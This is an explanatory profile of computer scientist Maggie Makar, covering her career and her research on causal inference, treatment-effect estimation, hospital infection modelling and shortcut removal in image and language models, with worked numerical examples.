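# Maggie Makar: career and research in causal inference and machine learning

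## Education, industry internships and the Michigan appointment

Maggie Makar is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works on machine learning and causal inference. Machine learning fits models to past data to make predictions. Causal inference estimates the effect of a change, such as a doctor giving a drug or a regulator tightening a pollution limit. Makar uses each field to improve the other. On her home page, she describes half of her research as causal inference that works with little data, and the other half as predictive models that use ideas from causality to be more robust. Most of the applications are medical.

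Makar received her bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in February 2013, after three short research jobs the year before. According to her CV from her doctoral studies, she worked as a research assistant at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from that month until August 2015. The work was closer to health policy than to computer science. Much of it used records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, and her main co-authors were the physician Ziad Obermeyer and the economist David Cutler. Obermeyer co-authored seven of the fifteen peer-reviewed papers on the CV. One, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2014, compared the health care and costs of patients with poor-prognosis cancer who did and did not use Medicare's hospice benefit. Another, from 2015, predicted short-term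 mortality among elderly patients from insurance claims. A 2017 paper, co-authored with the statistician Francesca Dominici, examined whether fine particles in the air cause deaths and hospital stays even at levels below the legal safety standard.

Makar then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), earning a master's in electrical engineering and computer science in May 2017 and then a PhD under John Guttag. Makar's CV lists the doctorate as "expected 05/2021", and MIT's library dates the thesis, *Machine learning and causality*, to June 2021.

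Her two posts in the technology industry were summer internships during her doctorate. She worked at Microsoft Research from June to September 2018 and at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, from June to September 2020. She wrote a paper connected to each internship, one with Adith Swaminathan and Emre Kiciman of Microsoft on estimating treatment effects, and one with a group that included Alexander D'Amour of Google on shortcut removal.

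She arrived at Michigan in 2021 as a Presidential Postdoctoral Fellow. The University of Michigan's *Maggie Makar receives NSF CAREER Award to develop machine learning models* dates her faculty appointment to 2023. But the podcast Casual Inference (2022) introduced her in March 2022 as both a postdoctoral fellow and an assistant professor, and the university's news items filed under her name include one welcoming new computer science faculty for 2021/22. The department probably offered her the professorship at the outset and let the fellowship run first, in which case she took up the faculty post in full in 2023, though neither the podcast nor the university states this.

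### Guttag's group at MIT

Makar trained in a group known as both the Data-Driven Inference Group and the Clinical and Applied Machine Learning Group. *Data-Driven Inference Group*, a fact sheet from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), lists her among eleven members and gives the group's research areas as predicting and reducing adverse medical events, matching patients to therapies and providers, non-invasive monitoring, and telemedicine. One project, which MIT describes as joint work with the University of Michigan, Harvard Medical School and the Brigham, produced a tool for judging the risk of death after a heart attack.

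MIT CSAIL's *John Guttag*, a profile last updated in March 2021, near the end of Makar's doctorate, lists his work on software engineering, mechanical theorem proving and hardware verification, and says he headed the electrical engineering and computer science department from 1999 to 2004. In a profile by Matt Busekroos, Guttag says that most of the group's imaging research went into fundamentals such as registration (lining up two scans) and segmentation (marking out the structures in one). Makar's papers instead cover treatment decisions and the spread of hospital infections. Guttag's remarks on insurance data are closer to her background. At Health at Scale, which he co-founded, he works almost entirely with billing records. These hold less information than clinical records but are far easier to get in volume, and he told Busekroos that with careful machine learning they yield "a pretty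 good model of someone's health". Makar had been working with records of that kind since her time at the Brigham.

In these years she co-authored research on treatment effects with Guttag, David Sontag and Fredrik Johansson. She also co-authored research on infections with Jenna Wiens, a Michigan computer scientist, and the infectious-disease physicians Erica Shenoy and David Hooper; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft joined them for a 2021 paper. Her link with Michigan was several years old when she moved there. She had given a talk in Ann Arbor in July 2016 and published with Wiens in 2018.

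### The group at Michigan

Makar's home page lists her as an assistant professor. The page may be out of date, because its newest paper is from 2024 and it links to a CV from September 2022. It also advertises for doctoral students. She names her students on a separate page, so her co-authors are the best public guide to who works with her.

Two of her papers have a single co-author each, which in computer science usually means a student writing with an adviser, though a publication list does not show who advises whom. In 2022 she and J. Zheng wrote about models that rely on several misleading features at once (Makar, *Publications*), and in 2024 she and R. Nafshi wrote about measuring how far apart two datasets are when some of the measurements are wrong. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is about insurers that report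 false diagnoses to Medicare. Its first author is Dylan Zapzalka. Its second, Trenton Chang, also assisted Makar in teaching a graduate course, but he names Wiens as his adviser. The other co-authors include researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Emory University, and the philanthropy Schmidt Futures funded the work.

Wiens is Makar's most regular collaborator at Michigan. They co-wrote two 2022 papers, one about models that rely on misleading features and one about learning treatment policies from past hospital records. Makar has also worked with Michigan's statisticians. A 2024 paper with C. Kausik, Yixin Wang, Ambuj Tewari and others deals with offline policy evaluation, which estimates how well a decision rule would have performed using only records of decisions that people made in some other way. This is difficult because those people may have acted on information missing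 from the records. Wang has been an assistant professor of statistics at Michigan since 2022 and earned a doctorate at Columbia under David Blei (Wang, 2025). Blei is the last author of a 2024 paper on language models that Makar co-wrote.

A bibliographic page, *Maggie Makar*, lists at least 22 papers from 2017 to 2025. It omits the earlier hospice and mortality studies, so her full output is larger. Its latest entry is the Medicare paper from May 2025, and the membership of her group may well have changed since then.

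### Cause and correlation in a hospital

The title of the 2014 hospice paper begins with "Association", and the title of the 2017 pollution paper begins with "Estimating the Causal Effect". An association, or correlation, is a pattern in what tends to occur together, while a causal effect is what would change if somebody intervened. One can be positive when the other is negative, as an example with an invented hospital shows.

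Suppose doctors at a hospital treat 200 heart-attack patients, 100 severe cases and 100 mild, and want to know whether a new drug saves lives. They give the drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Among the severe patients, 24 of the 80 who get the drug die (30%), compared with 8 of the 20 who don't get it (40%). Among the mild patients, 1 of the 20 who get the drug dies (5%), compared with 8 of the 80 who don't get it (10%). Patients on the drug die at a lower rate in both groups. But across both groups combined, 25 of the 100 patients who get the drug die, compared with only 16 of the 100 who don't get it, so the totals alone make it look as if the drug kills people.

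Severity has produced the false impression because it makes doctors more likely to prescribe the drug and patients more likely to die. A variable that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect is a confounder. *ExMAG* (2025), a paper on recovering causal structure from data, gives socio-economic status, age and lifestyle as examples from biomedical research.

A causal graph is a diagram of such relations, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The hospital's graph has arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to death, and from the drug to death. A missing arrow between two variables means that neither directly affects the other, which is often a stronger claim than an arrow makes. Data alone may not be enough to determine which arrows belong, so researchers often draw the graph from what experts know about the subject. In one example in *ExMAG*,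 the result of a standard method suggests that gender affects admission, while the paper's own method finds only a confounder behind the two.

To say exactly what "the effect of the drug" means, statisticians use potential outcomes. Each patient has two of them: $Y(1)$, what happens with the drug, and $Y(0)$, what happens without it. Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The treatment effect for that patient is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, and nobody can ever observe it, because each patient either gets the drug or does not. What the hospital can estimate is an average, by comparing patients of equal severity and then weighting each comparison by the share of patients it stands for:

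$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]=\sum_c\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=1,C=c]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=0,C=c]\big)\,P(C=c)$$

Here $T$ is the treatment and $C$ is severity. The drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points among severe patients and by 5 among mild ones. Each group is half of the total, so the average effect is a fall of 7.5 points. The raw totals showed a rise of 9 points.

This calculation depends on the three usual assumptions, which Zapzalka and colleagues set out. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which here means that among equally severe cases, the doctors' choice is unrelated to how a patient would have fared with or without the drug. The second is overlap, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting the drug and some chance of going without it. The third is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the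 patient actually received. The first is the weak point, since no statistical test can confirm it. If the doctors also noticed frailty and nobody wrote it down, the answer of 7.5 points is wrong and nothing in the records will reveal the error. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the drug. Hospitals often have only their records, so Makar's course description for *EECS 598-009*, her graduate class on causality and machine learning, covers hidden confounding and limited overlap as well as trials.

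Prediction goes wrong in a similar way. Suppose the hospital trains a model to predict which heart-attack patients will die, and its nurses put the sickest patients in the ward nearest to intensive care. The ward number then predicts death quite well, although moving a patient to another ward would not change the patient's chances. The ward is a shortcut, an easily learned feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but may stop doing so elsewhere. Severity affects both the choice of ward and death, just as it affected both the choice of drug and death, but the graph now has no arrow from ward to death. This similarity explains why tools from causal inference are useful to someone who only wants good predictions.

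Researchers commonly score such a model by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If 80% of the patients who died and 30% of those who survived were in the ward near intensive care, a model that uses only the ward ranks a pair correctly 56% of the time and ties 38% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.56 plus 0.19, or 0.75, which may look respectable. If the hospital then starts assigning patients to any free bed, the ward no longer carries information about severity, and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

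This kind of difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. The usual check, testing the model on patients held back from the training records, would not have revealed the failure to the hospital, because those patients were in the same wards under the same policy and the shortcut works on them too.

### The CAREER project

Makar holds a CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research. Her project, "From Fragile to Fortified: Harnessing Causal Reasoning for Trustworthy Machine Learning with Unreliable Data", addresses shortcuts and gaps in causal knowledge. The University of Michigan's announcement gives neither the date nor the amount of the award, but it mentions that she joined the faculty in 2023, so the announcement dates from that year or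 later.

The announcement describes two technical aims. The first is to devise training methods that stop a model from encoding correlations that conflict with known causal mechanisms. In the invented hospital, a clinician could specify that a patient's bed does not cause death, and the training method would keep the model from using the ward number. This depends on experts being right about the mechanism. The second aim is to measure how uncertain a prediction is when the causal knowledge behind it has gaps. If clinicians cannot say whether a feature affects the outcome or merely accompanies it, the model's predictions should carry a wider margin of error.

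Makar plans to apply the methods to the management of chronic pain. Imperfect data limit what a model can learn about health, but according to the University of Michigan, clinicians' knowledge of causes can fill in what is missing. The models should then perform well despite being trained on incomplete data, and should indicate how far clinicians can trust each prediction.

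## Research on treatment effects and hospital infections

Before her doctorate, Makar worked mostly on who receives care and what it costs. After the 2014 study, she published three more papers on hospice with Ziad Obermeyer and David Cutler. One is about savings from wider hospice use and another is about emergency care. In the third, published in *Health Affairs*, patients' enrolment in hospice was strongly related to their physicians' preferences. That affects how to interpret the 2014 comparison between patients who used hospice and patients who did not. A doctor who favours hospice may also order fewer scans and operations for everyone, and a patient who chooses hospice may have wanted less treatment anyway. Either would make hospice patients cheaper to treat even if hospice itself saved nothing.

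Makar's doctoral research was on methods for such problems. In her thesis, she argues that machine learning and causal inference can each help repair a weakness in the other. Predictive models often fail on data unlike their training data. She traces this to "underspecification", where many models fit the training data equally well and training error can't identify the ones that will work elsewhere. Knowing what causes what can narrow the choice. Causal methods have strong guarantees, but these usually assume far more data than a hospital has. Machine learning has tools for working out what a small sample can support.

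In Makar's thesis, a chapter on bounds supports the claim that machine learning can help causal inference. Chapters on shortcut removal and on infections under incomplete testing support the claim that causal knowledge can help prediction. Two earlier papers, on distilling treatment-effect models and on hidden carriers of infection, belong to the same two lines of work but are not part of the thesis.

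### Fewer questions for each patient

Methods that estimate individual treatment effects usually need the same variables for a new patient as for the patients in the training data. There may be dozens of these, and some may require a medical test. *A Distillation Approach to Data Efficient Individual Treatment Effect Estimation* (Makar, Swaminathan and Kıcıman, 2019) reduces the number needed for a new patient by separating two reasons for collecting a variable. The variable may be a confounder or an effect modifier, which is a characteristic that changes the size of the treatment effect.

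In the heart-attack example, severity was both, since the drug helped severe patients more. Suppose instead that it cut deaths by 10 percentage points in both groups. Analysts would still need to know each past patient's severity to adjust for confounding. But a doctor applying the result to a new patient could ignore severity, since the effect is 10 points for everyone. In symbols, let $x$ be all of a patient's characteristics and $z$ the effect modifiers among them:

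$$Y(0)=g(x),\qquad Y(1)=g(x)+f(z),\qquad Y(1)-Y(0)=f(z)$$

The complicated part, $g(x)$, cancels out of the treatment effect.

The method first trains a large "base model" on every variable, because leaving out a confounder would bias the estimates. This model estimates the effect for each person in the training data, and a decision tree then learns to reproduce those estimates. The algorithm finds the variable and cut-off that best separate people with large estimated effects from people with small ones, splits the group there, and repeats this within each part. A doctor with a new patient starts at the top of the tree and collects only the facts on that patient's path, so different patients need different tests. The doctor can also stop early and still have an estimate. The base model has already dealt with confounding, so the tree only has to describe how the effect varies and can be much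 simpler.

Nobody can observe a treatment's true effect on an individual, so Makar and colleagues tested distillation on 77 datasets from a causal inference competition. The datasets combined 58 real variables on 4,802 pregnant women with simulated treatments and outcomes. The base models were Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) and generalized random forests, two established methods that combine many decision trees. Distillation cut the number of variables needed by 88% for BART and by 91% for the forests.

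The paper reports little or no loss of accuracy, which is truer of the forests than of BART. In the 16 settings reported in most detail, distilling the forests raised the mean squared error by no more than 12%. With BART, the error more than doubled in some settings, in one case from 1.49 to 3.59. A tree's predictions change in steps, so it copies a smooth curve poorly. Still, the tree distilled from BART was more accurate than the full forest in all 16 settings, so a user with few test results would do better to distil the stronger model.

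The paper also applies the method to 89,840 births in Massachusetts in 1989 to estimate how a mother's smoking affects birth weight. The tree first splits on whether the mother drank alcohol during pregnancy. It needed about 15 variables per mother and matched BART's estimates to within 0.22 grams on average. This is good evidence that the tree reproduces BART's estimates, but only weak evidence that those estimates are correct. The researchers approximated the true effect with the difference in weight between the babies of two similar mothers, only one of whom smoked. BART's estimates differed from this figure by 580 grams on average. Two babies' weights can differ that much by chance, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of smoking.

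### Deciding from bounds

Knowing the treatment effect is sometimes not enough to make a decision. *Estimation of Bounds on Potential Outcomes For Decision Making* (Makar, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor considering a blood thinner for a patient who has had a stroke. The doctor monitors the International Normalized Ratio (INR), which reflects how long blood takes to clot and is healthy between 2 and 3 for such patients. A lower value raises the risk of a stroke from a clot, and a higher one the risk of a stroke from bleeding. A change of 1.5 might take a patient from 4 to a healthy 2.5, or from 5.5 to a still dangerous 4, so the doctor needs to know the potential outcomes themselves, but only roughly.

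Suppose the bounds on a patient's INR are 1.3 to 1.9 without the drug and 2.1 to 2.9 with it. Every value in the first interval is too low and every value in the second is healthy, so the doctor should prescribe the drug, even though its effect could be anywhere from 0.2 (2.1 − 1.9) to 1.6 (2.9 − 1.3). For another patient, the bounds might be 1.7 to 2.4 without the drug and 2.3 to 3.2 with it. Either choice could then result in a healthy or a harmful INR, so the doctor has to decide on other grounds.

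If each kind of interval misses the true value for at most 1% of patients, both intervals are right for at least 98% of them. This guarantee is an average over all patients, so it would still hold if the misses were concentrated in one small group.

Bounds can need less data because they can be simpler than what they enclose. The true relation between a patient's characteristics and INR may be a winding curve, which takes many patients to trace. Two straight lines, one above the curve and one below, may be enough to contain it. Makar and colleagues prove a limit on how often a learned bound will fail for new patients. It tightens as the number of patients grows and loosens with a measure of complexity:

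$$k\approx\left(\frac{r(A+B)}{\gamma}\right)^2+\text{a term for violations in the training data}$$

Here $r$ is the size of the inputs, $A$ limits how steep the lower bound can be, $B$ limits how far the upper bound can depart from it, and $\gamma$ is a safety margin between the bounds and the data. If nothing else changes, doubling the margin cuts the first term to a quarter, so the same guarantee can hold with fewer patients. A larger margin also widens the intervals, which may make them too vague to act on.

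The algorithm looks for the narrowest bounds that the training data rarely fall outside. To adjust for confounding, it gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unlikely for people like them. The user can define "narrowest" as the smallest average width, average squared width, or maximum width. The last choice suits a doctor who wants to avoid very vague predictions for a minority of patients.

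Makar and colleagues tested the method on records from a large trial of heparin, a blood thinner. The trial had not measured INR, so they simulated it from age. They also dropped 70% of the untreated patients over 70 to create confounding. They used only linear models and required bounds that would fail at most 1% of the time. For the INR under treatment, the squared-width version gave intervals 1.04 wide on average, compared with 2.41 for conformal intervals, a standard method that builds an interval around a single prediction. But quantile regression, an older technique that they prove is equivalent to their average-width version, gave 1.07. Most of the improvement over conformal intervals therefore came from fitting the bounds directly, which quantile regression already does.

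The choice of goal mattered more for the doctor's decision. Minimising the maximum width gave every patient an interval 1.16 wide. The healthy range is only 1 wide, so a doctor who required the whole interval to fall within it would never prescribe the drug.

In a harder test with only 200 training patients, the bounds were about as narrow as BART's and came closer to the requested failure rate. In her thesis, Makar repeated the test with a larger dataset, and BART gave narrower intervals at a similar failure rate. These results fit the argument that simple bounds are most useful when data are scarce.

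The distillation and bounds papers rely on the usual assumptions of overlap, consistency and no unmeasured confounding. As in the heart-attack example, the records would not reveal a hidden confounder. If doctors withhold heparin from patients who look likely to bleed, and nobody records this, the bounds for treatment will be too optimistic. A distilled tree would copy any bias in its base model. The width of the intervals does not account for hidden confounding. Makar and colleagues distinguish their bounds from sensitivity analysis, which estimates how far a hidden confounder could change the result.

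Overlap is easier to examine, since analysts can look for kinds of patients who all received the same treatment. But the authors warn that one version of the bounds algorithm, which shares information between treated and untreated patients, may give intervals that are too narrow for such patients.

### Infection from unseen carriers

The treatment-effect papers assume that each patient is a separate case, but with infections, one patient's outcome depends on who else is nearby. Makar studied *Clostridioides difficile* (C. difficile), a gut bacterium that spreads through spores in stool and causes more than 300,000 healthcare-associated infections a year in the United States. Some people carry it without symptoms. When she began this work, official US guidance recommended testing only patients with symptoms, so hospitals did not know who these carriers were.

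Makar, Guttag and Wiens (2017), in *Learning the Probability of Activation in the Presence of Latent Spreaders*, treat each contact's carrier status as an unknown to estimate. Their model follows the infection in stages. Each contact $j$ has a probability of spreading it that depends on characteristics $x_j$, such as medicines and medical history. The spreaders among patient $i$'s contacts determine the chance that $i$ is exposed. Exposure and the patient's own characteristics then determine the chance of infection:

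$$P(j\text{ spreads})=\sigma(u^\top x_j),\qquad P(i\text{ infected})=\sigma(w^\top x_i+w_e\eta_i)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\eta_i$ is 1 if the patient was exposed and 0 otherwise, and $u$, $w$ and $w_e$ are weights that the model learns from the data.

With $s$ spreaders among $n$ contacts, the average chance of exposure is $(1+s)/(2+n)$. A patient whose only contact is a spreader has a chance of 2/3. If the patient also meets nine harmless people, the chance falls to 2/12. This feature of the model is questionable because meeting harmless people does not make the spreader less infectious.

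Nobody observes who is spreading the infection, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates who was spreading it from the current weights and from who fell ill, then uses those estimates to improve the weights. If a sick patient's other contacts already explain the exposure, the estimate for the remaining contact depends only on that person's own characteristics. An exact calculation would double in size with each extra contact, so the researchers use an approximation.

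In simulated networks of 500 people, the model predicted infections better than a model without the network whenever exposure affected infection risk. The researchers also evaluated it on hospital data covering 20,147 admissions between May 2012 and May 2014, with 305 infections diagnosed after the fifth day. They trained the model on the first year and tested it on the second. One network linked patients who shared a room, and a separate network linked patients who received drugs from the same nurse on the same day.

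The best AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.700 for the best alternative and 0.698 for a model that ignored contacts. At a 10% false positive rate, the best version detected 32.4% of infections, compared with 30.0% for the best alternative. Makar and colleagues calculate that a 2-point improvement would affect 6,000 patients a year across the United States. That is a lot to infer from one hospital, where the best version would have detected roughly four more infections than the best alternative if about half of the 305 infections fell in the test year.

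The weights may be more useful than the small gain in accuracy. Treatment for C. difficile had the largest negative weight for spreading it, which the researchers take as a sign that the hospital's precautions with diagnosed patients worked. Several broad-spectrum antibiotics and a diarrhoea medicine had the largest positive weights, which makes medical sense because such antibiotics let the bacterium flourish and diarrhoea spreads it. A hospital could use the weights to decide whom to test. But the weights are associations, and the researchers could not check whether the suspected carriers were carriers because the hospital had tested only about 10% of patients.

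### Learning from biased testing

In *Exploiting structured data for learning contagious diseases under incomplete testing*, Makar, West and colleagues (2021) address the testing problem. If doctors test mostly people with symptoms, a model learns mostly from those people. There is then a distribution shift when the hospital wants predictions for everyone, including silent carriers and healthy patients, who were rare in the training data.

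The method uses what is known about how infections spread to fill in missing test results. If two patients had contact only with each other and one later tests positive, the untested patient was probably carrying the infection. The algorithm uses this reasoning to give each untested person a provisional label. It then trains a neural network to predict both the known results and the provisional labels, updates the labels, and repeats the process. To correct for biased testing, it gives more weight to people whose characteristics made them unlikely to be tested.

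Makar and colleagues identify two conditions that make this work. The first is that infected people pass the infection to most of their contacts, which they call being "potent"; otherwise, a person's contacts reveal little. The second is that untested carriers differ in their characteristics from untested healthy people, since the model cannot otherwise distinguish the two groups, even with good provisional labels.

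In her thesis, Makar checked both conditions with simulated people of three types: those who develop symptoms if exposed, silent carriers, and the immune. Images of handwritten digits stood in for their characteristics. In the test of potency, 10% of people were tested, and infected people were five times as likely to be tested as uninfected ones. The method clearly outperformed the others when carriers were five times as likely to meet non-immune people as immune ones, but not when the two were equally likely. It also lost its advantage when she altered the carriers' images to resemble those of immune people, though it still did no worse than the others. When she used the predictions to decide whom to test and isolate, infections fell further than with any rival model that had not been given people's infection status in advance.

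The method also performed better than the alternatives on hospital records of C. difficile. Makar and colleagues could not directly score its predictions for silent carriers, who had not been tested. They used a proxy for untested infection instead, so the strength of the result depends on how good the proxy is.

The method also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being tested, and the contact network to be complete. Makar argues that a complete network is more plausible in a hospital, which records most contacts, than elsewhere. The correction for biased testing uses only recorded characteristics, so it fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell in some way the records omit, a problem much like unmeasured confounding. A hospital could find out how much this matters by testing a random sample of patients who have no symptoms.

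## Removing shortcuts from image and language models

The hospital in the earlier example could stop its model from using the ward number by deleting it from the records. A shortcut in an image is harder to remove because it is part of the same pixel data as everything else. For example, most photographs of gulls include water, so a neural network can use the water as a shortcut for identifying gulls.

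In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2022), Makar, Packer and colleagues developed a training method that discourages a network from using such a shortcut. Makar did part of the work during her Google internship. The method needs an auxiliary label, an extra label that records the value of the suspected shortcut for each training image. For the gulls, the main label is the type of bird and the auxiliary label is the background. Once trained, the network needs only the image.

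### Weights and a penalty

In the paper's causal graph, arrows lead from the type of bird $Y$ and the background $V$ to the image $X$. The arrow from $Y$ passes through $X^*$, the part of the image that depends on the bird. A dashed line joins $Y$ and $V$ because they are correlated but neither causes the other. Gulls live near water, but changing the background of a photograph would not change the bird in it.

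Makar and colleagues consider distribution shifts in which only the correlation between $Y$ and $V$ changes. A network that used only $X^*$ would perform equally well under any such shift. The features that make up $X^*$ are unknown, so the method aims for such a network indirectly, using weights and a penalty.

The weights make the training data resemble a world in which bird and background are unrelated:

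$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

The top of the fraction is how common a combination would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of water birds and half of land birds, and 90% of each kind are on the matching background. That gives 450 photographs of each matching combination and 50 of each mismatched one. If bird and background were unrelated, there would be 250 of each combination. A matching photograph gets a weight of 250/450, or about 0.56, and a mismatched one gets 250/50, or 5.

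The penalty applies to the network's representation, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that it computes from an image before making a prediction. If the representation ignores the background, its distribution should be the same for photographs on water and on land. Makar and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function in a broad family can produce. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. Training then minimises

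$$\sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(\phi\mid V=0,\ \phi\mid V=1\big)$$

where $h$ turns the representation into a prediction, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The MMD uses the same weights as the errors.

Without the weights, the penalty would push the network to discard information about the birds themselves. In the raw data, 90% of the birds on water are water birds, compared with 10% of those on land, so even a network that used only the birds would represent the two groups very differently. After weighting, half the birds in each group are water birds, so such a network incurs no penalty.

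With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough. But with 1,000 photographs, the 100 mismatched ones carry half the total weight, so a few unusual pictures can sway the result. The penalty makes training more stable by ruling out networks that encode the background. For linear models, Makar and colleagues prove that the penalty can narrow the range of candidate models without excluding the best one. It should therefore help even when the training data contain no misleading correlation.

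A network can also keep the penalty low on its training images but not on new ones. The researchers therefore first reject any network whose MMD on held-out images differs significantly from zero, then choose the best performer among the rest.

### Birds and chest X-rays

For the first test, Makar and colleagues pasted photographs of gulls and warblers onto water and land backgrounds. They trained networks on data in which 90% of the backgrounds matched the bird, then varied that percentage in the test data. Over 20 simulations, the full method had a higher average AUROC than the alternatives, and its advantage was clearest where the test data differed most from the training data. When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found that the weighted penalty contributed most of the improvement. Networks with the penalty also did better when bird and background were unrelated in training,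 as the theory predicts.

The second test used real chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the main label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. The researchers left out many women without pneumonia, so 90% of the women in the training data had the disease and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had pneumonia. The results are averages over five simulations.

| Training method | AUROC, shifted data | AUROC, same as training |
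|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The largest gain is over standard training, but it is also the least reliable, because standard training scored only 0.71 even on data like its own, where a shortcut should have helped, and its results varied a lot between simulations. Adding the penalty to the weights raised the score from 0.69 to 0.75, which is better evidence that the penalty helps. The full method's score still fell by 0.10 when the data shifted, so the method probably reduced the network's reliance on sex without eliminating it.

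An independent benchmark by Müller and Berens (2026), *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, supports the general strategy. It compared several methods on three datasets, including chest X-rays with sex as the shortcut. The best models combined rebalanced data with training that separates the shortcut from the rest of the representation, and outperformed models trained with rebalancing alone. The benchmark did not include Makar's exact method. Its MMD penalty compares two parts of each representation, while hers compares two groups of images.

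### Unknown shortcuts and wrong labels

The main limitation of the 2022 method is that someone must know the shortcut and label it. Makar and colleagues suggest looking for candidates with interpretability tools, which indicate what a network relies on, but deciding which candidates are shortcuts takes knowledge of the subject. The method as tested also handles only one shortcut with two values.

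Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, start from a long list of auxiliary labels and identify which ones could be shortcuts. Their example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. The type of camera affects the photograph and may correlate with the disease, so it is a possible shortcut. A high sugar intake can cause the disease but probably doesn't affect the photograph except through the disease, so the network can't use it as a shortcut. The method therefore keeps a label only if two statistical tests show that it is related to the disease after accounting for the other labels, and to the image after accounting for both the disease and the other labels.

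Such tests are unreliable on raw images, which contain too many pixels. Zheng and Makar first train a network to predict all the auxiliary labels from the image, then run the second test on its predictions. In a bird experiment with 12 auxiliary labels, this method found the two real shortcuts in all 10 simulations, while testing the raw images found both in only one.

The evidence from medical images is weaker. Zheng and Makar added black patches to retinal photographs as an artificial shortcut and reversed the correlation at test time. Their method scored 0.72, with a standard error of 0.026, compared with 0.69 for standard training. The experiment had only one candidate shortcut, so it did not test the method's ability to choose among several.

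The auxiliary labels may be wrong. If a hospital has recorded some patients in the wrong group, the MMD between the recorded groups can differ from the MMD between the real ones. In *Partial identification of the maximum mean discrepancy with mismeasured data*, Nafshi and Makar (2024) calculate upper and lower bounds on the true MMD. Their algorithm finds the upper bound by looking for the set of possibly misplaced records that would make the two groups most different if moved back, and the lower bound by looking for the set that would make them most alike.

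Their 2023 preprint *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data* describes a test of whether a pneumonia model's predictions differ by race. The researchers relabelled 20% of the Black patients as White, choosing those whose relabelling would distort the comparison most. With samples of 100 patients, the method's bounds contained the true value in every trial, while intervals from ordinary resampling missed it in 94% of trials. The user has to know or estimate what share of the records is wrong, but not which ones.

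*Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information* (Zapzalka and Makar, 2026) addresses shortcuts that nobody has identified. Instead of naming the shortcut, developers collect mediators for training. Mediators are variables on the causal path between the input and the label, such as a radiologist's notes when a doctor made the diagnosis from them. A "teacher" model learns from the mediators, and a "student" model then learns to reproduce its predictions from ordinary inputs, much as the distilled trees in Makar's earlier work copied a larger model. Zapzalka and Makar report better results than several existing methods on two image datasets and one text dataset.

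### Correcting a language model without retraining

All of these methods change how a developer trains a model, but someone using a large language model usually has neither its training data nor the computing power to retrain it. In October 2026, Makar and her former adviser John Guttag published *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* with Katie Matton and Rosalind Picard of MIT. Their method leaves the model as it is and changes the text it is given.

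The method makes several counterfactual edits, which are copies of the text that differ only in the shortcut. If the shortcut is gender, one copy describes a man and another describes a woman with the same career. The language model classifies each copy, and the method takes a weighted average:

$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,M(x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the copy with shortcut value $s$, $M(x_s)$ is the model's predicted probability for that copy, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. The average no longer depends on the gender in the original text, as long as the edits are accurate and the weights don't depend on that gender.

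Suppose a model learns to classify biographies as those of paralegals or attorneys from equal numbers of each, but 95% of the paralegals are women and 95% of the attorneys are men. It is then given two biographies that differ only in the person's gender, and the rest of the content makes it 80% likely that the person is a paralegal, which is odds of 4 to 1. Women were 19 times as common among the paralegals as among the attorneys, so the odds for the woman rise to 76 to 1, a probability of 0.987, and the model would label her a paralegal. The odds for the man fall to 4 to 19, a probability of 0.174, so it would label him an attorney even though the rest of his biography is identical.

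Uniform weights give each copy a weight of one half, so the average is 0.58. This is too low, but it no longer depends on gender. It also keeps biographies in the right order. Changing the gender multiplies the odds by the same factor for every biography, so one with a higher true probability always gets a higher average. AUROC depends only on the order, so in theory uniform weights achieve the best AUROC possible without the shortcut. But they worsen calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

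The optimal weights correct this too. They are the shares of men and women among training biographies with the same content. In the example, the share of women is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so the share of men is 0.23. The weighted average is 0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.174 = 0.80, which is the true value.

A user can't look up these shares without the training data, but the language model's probabilities may reflect them. Besides classifying a text, the model can compute the text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments. If biographies like this one were usually about women in the training data, the model should assign a higher probability to the copy about a woman. The model-based weights are these probabilities, scaled to add up to 1. They equal the optimal weights if the model's probabilities match its training data and the copies differ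 in probability only because of the shortcut. A clumsy edit violates the second condition, because awkward wording makes a text less probable whatever the person's gender.

Matton and colleagues use three checks to decide between the two kinds of weights. None of them needs the correct answers.

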